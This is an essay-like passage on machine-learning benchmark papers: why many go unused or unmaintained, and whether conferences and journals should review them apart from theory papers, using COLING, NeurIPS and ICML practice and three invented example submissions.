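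Few of the safety benchmarks seem to have caught on. Of the 195 in the catalogue, only seven count as popular, and 137 have code repositories that the catalogue classes as stale. A benchmark with a stale repository may still be in use, since a finished test may need no changes. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that no central record shows which benchmarks researchers actually run. It relies on citations and on stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects to bookmark them, but people can cite or star a benchmark without using it.

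The clearest harm is in research on geospatial models, which analyse satellite images and similar data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The number that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Papers share so few benchmarks that nobody can rank the models from published results, and authors could easily pick ones on which their own models do well. The field's Gini coefficient is 0.51, not far below the median that Koch and colleagues reported, although the field's main problem is too little agreement on which benchmarks to use.

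Neglect of datasets causes other problems. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that researchers used Iris, a classic set of flower measurements, for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different numbers were in circulation. Published results on Iris are therefore not always comparable. A set of German bank records from 1994 has eight variables with wrong or muddled descriptions. A statistician traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty one is still widely used. Researchers may keep using a dataset even after it is withdrawn. In a study of six prominent withdrawals, the creators of three datasets gave no reason for withdrawing them, and papers based on withdrawn data still pass peer review.

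Researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark or dataset but little for maintaining it, so some become inaccessible. Vanschoren admits that quite a few datasets and benchmarks from the NeurIPS track are no longer accessible, often because their authors gave too little thought to hosting and maintenance.

AI tools have made new test items much easier to produce, as Cheng and colleagues showed by automatically generating variations on GSM8K. Such items are less original than GSM1k's hand-written problems, but either set could be the basis of a benchmark paper. None of the counts measures how much of the recent growth is due to these tools. Safety researchers had the same tools but apparently produced fewer benchmarks.

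Defenders could reply that unused benchmarks do little harm. Most papers of any kind find few users, a narrow test may be what a small group needs, and saturated benchmarks have to be replaced. This is convincing for a specialised dataset that its authors maintain, but less so for geospatial models. Reviewers could partly remedy the problem there by asking method papers to include results on a small common set of tests, whatever else they report.

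Neglected benchmarks need maintenance and an orderly retirement process. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that retirement should be fairly easy for tests of leading language models, because researchers can run a replacement immediately, without training the models specially for it. Longjohn and colleagues want the sites that host data to number each version, name a contact for questions, and require creators to explain why they have withdrawn a dataset.

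## The argument for judging benchmark papers apart from theory

Better maintenance would help neglected benchmarks, but it would not settle whether benchmark papers belong alongside theory. The case for treating them separately starts from what each kind of paper offers:

1. Reviewers should judge a paper by criteria suited to what it offers.
2. A benchmark paper mainly offers an instrument, while a theory paper mainly offers an explanation or a proof.
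3. Any single set of criteria misjudges one of them.
4. Different criteria require separate tracks or venues.

If all four premises are true, conferences and journals should review benchmark papers separately. The weakest premise is that different criteria require separate tracks. Without it, the argument supports judging the two kinds of paper by different criteria, which a single venue can do.

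### What a paper offers and what a venue needs

Judging a paper by what it offers is hard to object to. A reviewer would be wrong to mark down a theory paper for lacking a test set or a dataset paper for lacking a proof.

But editors must decide both whether a paper is good of its kind and whether their readers need it. Criteria suited to the paper settle only whether it is good. A very good benchmark could still fail the Alignment Journal's test of value to its readers, and rejecting it for that reason would not misjudge its quality.

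A journal that declines benchmark papers without review therefore doesn't break the rule in the first premise, because its editors haven't judged the papers' quality. The harm comes later, if a hiring committee treats the rejection as a judgment of quality.

### Instruments that are also experiments

Many papers fit the division between instruments and explanations. In its advice on choosing a track, NeurIPS (2026) puts the ImageNet paper in Evaluations and Datasets. It puts *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which proves a connection between neural networks and an older family of methods, under theory in the main track. Some mixed papers are also easy to place. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced a model that outlines objects in images, along with the dataset used to train it. NeurIPS would send it to the main track because it is mostly about the model.

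The division doesn't work when researchers build a dataset to test an idea. HANS, the set of sentence pairs that revealed BERT's reliance on shared words, is a benchmark that other teams can use, but it was also an experiment that tested a prediction that could have been wrong.

A 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues is an even clearer case. Many researchers then thought that neural networks did well on new data for the same reasons as older models, such as limits on the patterns a model could fit. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on altered data, including photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted those labels too. A network that can fit anything has no such limit, so the limit cannot explain why it does well on new photographs when trained on correct labels. NeurIPS lists this paper under negative results in the main track, although its result depended largely on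 the altered data.

Theorists also build instruments, such as the Ladder and Dwork and colleagues' measure of fairness.

Influential papers often combine an idea with something other researchers can use. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, examined a group of papers that had changed the field's direction, including AlexNet and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. These papers typically gave researchers something new to build on, test against or dispute, such as a proposed benchmark, a measurement method or a programme of experiments that could fail. A rule that sorts papers into instruments and ideas would therefore have trouble classifying some of the field's most important work. The group includes only papers already known to be influential, so it cannot show that adding a benchmark makes a paper influential.

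### Different questions, similar standards

Reviewers sometimes apply the wrong criteria to benchmark papers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), which proposes a credit system for reviewers, gives examples that its authors encountered while reviewing for leading conferences. In one, a reviewer treated the low scores of the methods tested as a weakness of the benchmark. Low scores count against a paper that proposes a method, but in a benchmark paper they usually mean that methods have room to improve on the test. Another reviewer complained that a benchmark might not cover every possible real-world use. That is true of any dataset, and the reply compares the complaint to faulting a method paper for not testing on every dataset.

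These are a few anecdotes from people who disagreed with the other reviewers, so they don't show how common the problem is. Vanschoren claims more broadly that before NeurIPS had a separate track, the anonymity requirement alone kept out most good work on data. He gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

The main evidence against this argument is that NeurIPS spent two years bringing the datasets track's standards closer to the main track's. That should have been a serious mistake if a single set of criteria had to misjudge one kind of paper. But the chairs brought the tracks closer in their procedures and in how good a paper has to be. They kept separate checks on data, so reviewers in the two tracks still did not use a single set of criteria.

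In 2026 reviewers in both tracks assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. The instructions that NeurIPS (2026) gives for theory papers and those that NeurIPS gives for benchmarks turn these words into quite different questions:

| Criterion | Theory paper | Benchmark paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Are the proofs correct and the assumptions appropriate? | Is the choice of tasks and items rigorous? |
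| Clarity | Do the authors explain the idea behind the proof? | Could another team run the benchmark? |
| Significance | Does it offer a useful new framework or progress on a known problem? | Does it fill a gap or allow reliable comparisons? |
| Originality | Is there a new proof technique, or a new way to define the problem? | Is there a new task design, or a new finding about existing benchmarks? |

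Reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. Swapping the two columns of questions would produce absurd reviews. The third premise is therefore right that the two kinds of paper need different detailed questions, but it is wrong if it means that they cannot share a standard.

A general review form can also account for data. NeurIPS asks reviewers of ordinary main-track papers whether the work provides unique data or introduces new tasks or metrics, so a reviewer who followed those instructions could give a dataset considerable credit.

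### One conference with six review forms

The best evidence that different criteria don't require separate tracks comes from COLING, a computational linguistics conference. In *Towards better interdisciplinary science*, Derczynski and Bender (2021) describe how they ran its 2018 programme. They thought that the usual single review form made it harder to publish anything but the dominant kind of paper, so they wrote a form for each of six types of paper. Authors chose their paper's type, which determined the form, while its topic determined who reviewed it.

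| Paper type | Submitted | Accepted, excluding withdrawn papers | Average reviewer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 657 | 37.9% | 3.51 |
| Linguistic analysis | 163 | 33.3% | 3.42 |
| Resource, such as a dataset | 106 | 32.3% | 3.50 |
| Reproduction of earlier work | 35 | 48.6% | 3.54 |
| Position | 31 | 32.0% | 3.36 |
| Survey | 25 | 54.5% | 3.58 |

The acceptance rate for resource papers was 5.6 points lower than for engineering experiments, but with only about 100 resource papers, the gap could easily be chance. Reviewers felt equally confident about both types, but they had been assigned by topic and not for any skill with data, so their confidence doesn't show that they were competent to judge resource papers.

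Of the 434 authors who answered a survey, 91% thought that paper types were a good idea. Among the reviewers who replied, about 30% found the forms better than usual for judging each type, and 57% found them about as good as usual. But only 128 of more than 1,200 reviewers replied, and nobody reviewed the same papers on a single form for comparison. So COLING shows that one venue can use several forms without much trouble, but not that the forms greatly improved its decisions.

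It also didn't test theory papers as a separate type. Some people had suggested adding one, but Derczynski and Bender wanted to keep the list short.

ICML has even less separation. Its 2026 call for papers lists new datasets among the main track's topics and handles only position papers separately. According to Hugging Face's *icml 2026* (2026), the conference accepted several benchmark and dataset papers that year, including AVI-Bench, which tests models on sound and vision together, and ROAMM, which contains 50 hours of brain and eye recordings from 44 people as they read.

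The case for separate treatment is stronger for position papers than for benchmark papers, because the criteria for position papers conflict with those for ordinary papers. ICML asks for original research and new results in its main track, but it judges a position paper on whether the argument is compelling and deserves attention, even if the reviewer disagrees with it. Theory and benchmark papers differ less, since both can present original research with claims that a reviewer can check.

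If every kind of paper that needed different criteria also needed its own track, there would be no obvious limit to the number of tracks. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues propose a track for refutations. *Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) proposes that reviewers judge close studies of individual models on their own terms, but it calls for only a new submission category, along with venues that bring different kinds of model research together. Combining a separate category with shared venues is sensible, and it would work for benchmark papers too.

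Separate tracks still have practical advantages. Their chairs can recruit reviewers who know about data and can set up automatic checks of hosted files. These advantages matter more at NeurIPS, which by Schaeffer and Kazdan's count received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, than at COLING, which received 1,017. But a separate track doesn't increase the number of qualified reviewers, and the NeurIPS organisers still found too few in 2025.

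### Three policies

Judging benchmark papers "apart from theory" can mean any of three policies, each with a different justification. A conference can give them a separate track, a journal can exclude them, or a journal can admit them only when they contain a conceptual advance.

The best reason for a separate track is that it lets good data work be published as a full conference paper after suitable checks. Reviewers open the files, look for missing documentation and ask which claims the data can support. A separate track suits a large conference that can find enough reviewers.

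A small journal has a good reason to exclude benchmark papers, because it has few editors and needs readers to know what it is for. The Alignment Journal started with eight senior editors, and it says that their expertise influences its choice of topics. If 5% of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS track in 2025 went to the journal instead, each senior editor would have about 12 more to handle, and many would need someone to inspect a dataset. A clear exclusion also saves authors from waiting months for a predictable rejection.

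This reason doesn't depend on benchmark papers being less valuable, and it becomes weaker as the journal grows. It also cannot justify exclusion everywhere, because if every respected venue left data checking to others, nobody would do it.

Requiring a conceptual advance selects papers by what readers learn from them, regardless of what the authors produced. Under this rule, a dataset that overturns a common belief can be accepted, while a routine set of questions is rejected. The Alignment Journal already applies a similar rule to evaluation papers. But "conceptual advance" is vague, so editors have to read further into each paper before they can decide, and authors have a reason to add theory that an ordinary dataset doesn't need.

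The four-premise argument supports only the separate track. Editors who exclude benchmark papers need a different argument, about what their journal is for.

### Status and borderline papers

Some researchers worry that a separate track will turn data work into second-class research. Vanschoren had the same worry when the NeurIPS track began. He says the hardest part was keeping its standards as high as the main track's, because its reviewers had less experience.

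The worry that a separate track would have less prestige has proved mostly unfounded at NeurIPS, where one of the four best papers of 2025 came from the datasets and benchmarks track. Even a less prestigious track would have been an improvement on the years when the conference accepted almost no dataset papers. The objection is much stronger when a venue excludes benchmark papers, especially if that practice spreads from a specialised journal to the venues where publication decides careers.

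Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues use a critique in the online journal *Distill* as an example of what can happen to work outside the main venues. The critique has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes, a well-known one about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. This comparison is not very informative, because most critiques of famous papers get fewer citations than the papers themselves. A fairer test would compare similar critiques in *Distill* and at a large conference.

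Borderline papers cause trouble under every policy. At COLING, 78.8% of surveyed authors found it clear which type their paper was, so about a fifth did not. Derczynski and Bender thought authors had misclassified plenty of papers, but moved none because they couldn't think of a fair way to do it. A mistake usually meant that reviewers used a form that didn't suit the paper.

Choosing the wrong track can do more harm at NeurIPS, where authors cannot change tracks later. In one of NeurIPS's examples, researchers test language models on legal tasks with the help of lawyers. The paper can go to the Evaluations and Datasets track if the tests are the main contribution, or to the main track if they lead to a new model adapted for law. When the choice is unclear, NeurIPS advises authors to pick the track by how they want reviewers to evaluate the paper.

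That advice is practical, but two teams with nearly the same results could face different questions because they wrote different introductions. At the Alignment Journal, the senior editors handle borderline cases and appeals, which may produce more careful decisions but takes a lot of their time. The problem is easiest to fix at a venue with several forms and no separate tracks, because an editor could ask a reviewer to answer a few more questions.

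### The ICML workshop on theory and benchmarks

A more serious objection is that separation may cut theory off from tests that could refute it. Researchers held a workshop at ICML in Seoul in July 2026 to bring theory and benchmarks together, and ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) sets out their case. Benchmarks record what a model has already done, but that doesn't guarantee how it will perform on harder or different tasks. Theorists study such questions, but their results rarely influence benchmark design. The organisers want to use theory to help design tests, and then use the results to correct the theory.

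One of the topics in the call for papers was benchmarks with a built-in setting for difficulty. A simple example shows how such a benchmark could test a theory. Suppose a theory says that a model solving a problem in several steps makes mistakes independently at each step and never recovers from one. If it gets a single step right with probability p, its chance of solving a problem with k steps is

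pᵏ.

If a model's mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, a model that is right on 95% of single steps should solve 77% of five-step problems, 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step problems. A benchmark with 500 problems of each length could test this prediction. Its 95% margin of error would be about 4 points, so a score of 85% on the ten-step problems would be far above the predicted 60%. That would suggest that the mistakes are not independent or that the model corrects some of them. The researchers would first have to make sure that the steps in long problems were as hard as the single steps.

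An ordinary collection of hard questions would be a much weaker test of the theory, because its long problems would probably differ from the short ones in many ways besides length. The benchmark's makers learn from the theorist what to vary, then report back whether the prediction holds.

A dispute about "model collapse" shows why such tests matter. Several prominent papers predicted that generative models would quickly get worse if developers trained them on the output of earlier models. Critics, including several members of Schaeffer and Kazdan's team, replied that these papers had trained each new model only on the latest model's output. They report that models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data got little or no worse. The original predictions followed from an unrealistic assumption, so people who read only those papers would have been misled about what to expect.

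The workshop was one of 44 that ICML chose from 247 proposals, and it accepted more than 100 papers, according to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026). Kitware, a software company, is also part of a DARPA programme called AIQ that tries to put the idea into practice. Some teams in the programme develop mathematical theories that predict AI models' outputs with formal guarantees, and Kitware builds the software that tests those predictions on full-scale models.

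This division of labour keeps the theorists and the testers in different teams, much as separate tracks do, but it also requires the theorists to make predictions that someone else will check. Kitware employs one of the workshop's organisers and has an interest in the programme's success. Its report describes the arrangement but does not list the failed predictions, which would be the best evidence that the arrangement works.

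The workshop also had a limited effect on how researchers get credit. Its papers were non-archival, so they don't count as formal publications and their authors still have to choose a conference or journal to submit them to. A separate track needn't keep theory and benchmarks apart if both tracks accept papers that combine them. Excluding benchmark papers is riskier, because a journal could publish a theory and then reject the dataset that refutes it. The Alignment Journal reduces this risk by inviting refutations of published results, but its editors would have to recognise when a dataset refutes one.

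### Three invented submissions

Three imaginary papers show how much the choice of policy matters.

The first is a set of 2,000 questions about drug interactions, with scores for ten existing models. Pharmacists have checked the answers. For a model that scores 70%, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the test can separate models that differ by more than a few points.

The second is the multi-step dataset from the workshop example. Its makers controlled the difficulty of each step, and their results refute the theory that mistakes are independent and permanent.

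The third is a theorem about when one model's lead over another transfers to a new test set, with no experiments. Suppose model A's chance of answering correctly is at least δ higher than model B's on most items. On the remaining share of items, ε, nothing is known, so in the worst case B is always right and A always wrong. A's average lead is then at least

(1 − ε)δ − ε,

which is above zero whenever ε is less than δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 5 percentage points, A is sure to have the higher expected score on any test where the exceptions make up less than about 4.8% of the items.

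| Submission | Separate track | Exclusion | Conceptual advance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug questions | Reviewed as a benchmark | Declined without review | Declined |
| Multi-step dataset | Reviewed, in either track | Depends on whether editors call it a dataset paper | Reviewed |
| Ranking theorem | Reviewed, in either track | Reviewed | Reviewed, if the advance is large enough |

The drug questions could do well at NeurIPS, but only if the authors explained what the ten scores show about a model's usefulness in a pharmacy and what they leave out. Editors with either of the other policies could agree that the questions are an excellent test and still decline the paper. This disagreement comes from the first premise, because the NeurIPS reviewers would judge the paper by what it offers, while the editors would ask what their own readers need.

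The policies lead to different decisions about the multi-step dataset because the second premise is false for it. The dataset is both an instrument and a test of an explanation. An editor with a strict exclusion rule might decline the paper if it were titled "A Dataset of Multi-Step Problems" but send it to reviewers if it were titled "Mistakes in Multi-Step Reasoning Are Not Independent". That rule is bad because it depends so much on the title. Requiring a conceptual advance works better here because the refutation is the same whatever the title.

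NeurIPS would review the paper under either title, but the authors would have to choose a track. The main track requires a negative result to include a careful analysis and contradict a popular belief, so the paper could fail there if few people had believed the theory. Reviewers in the Evaluations and Datasets track would focus more on how the authors built the data and whether the conclusions follow from it. The authors could reasonably prefer either track's criteria.

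The ranking theorem would pass editorial screening under all three policies, although some reviewers might find the contribution too small because the proof is so short. At NeurIPS, the decision could depend on the track. Reviewers wouldn't mark it down as a theory paper for having no experiments. It would also be eligible for Evaluations and Datasets, because the NeurIPS call for papers includes formal work on how to design evaluations. But reviewers there would ask whether the method changes any conclusions about existing benchmarks, and the authors couldn't answer without trying it on some.

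This difference supports the third premise, since the same paper could pass one set of questions and fail the other, but it counts against the fourth, because the paper needs to be judged on both. A theorist can check the inequality quickly. Someone who works with benchmarks would know to ask how often the exceptions stay below 4.8%, and so whether the theorem applies to any test that people use. A venue that kept both kinds of reviewer together could assign the paper to one of each.
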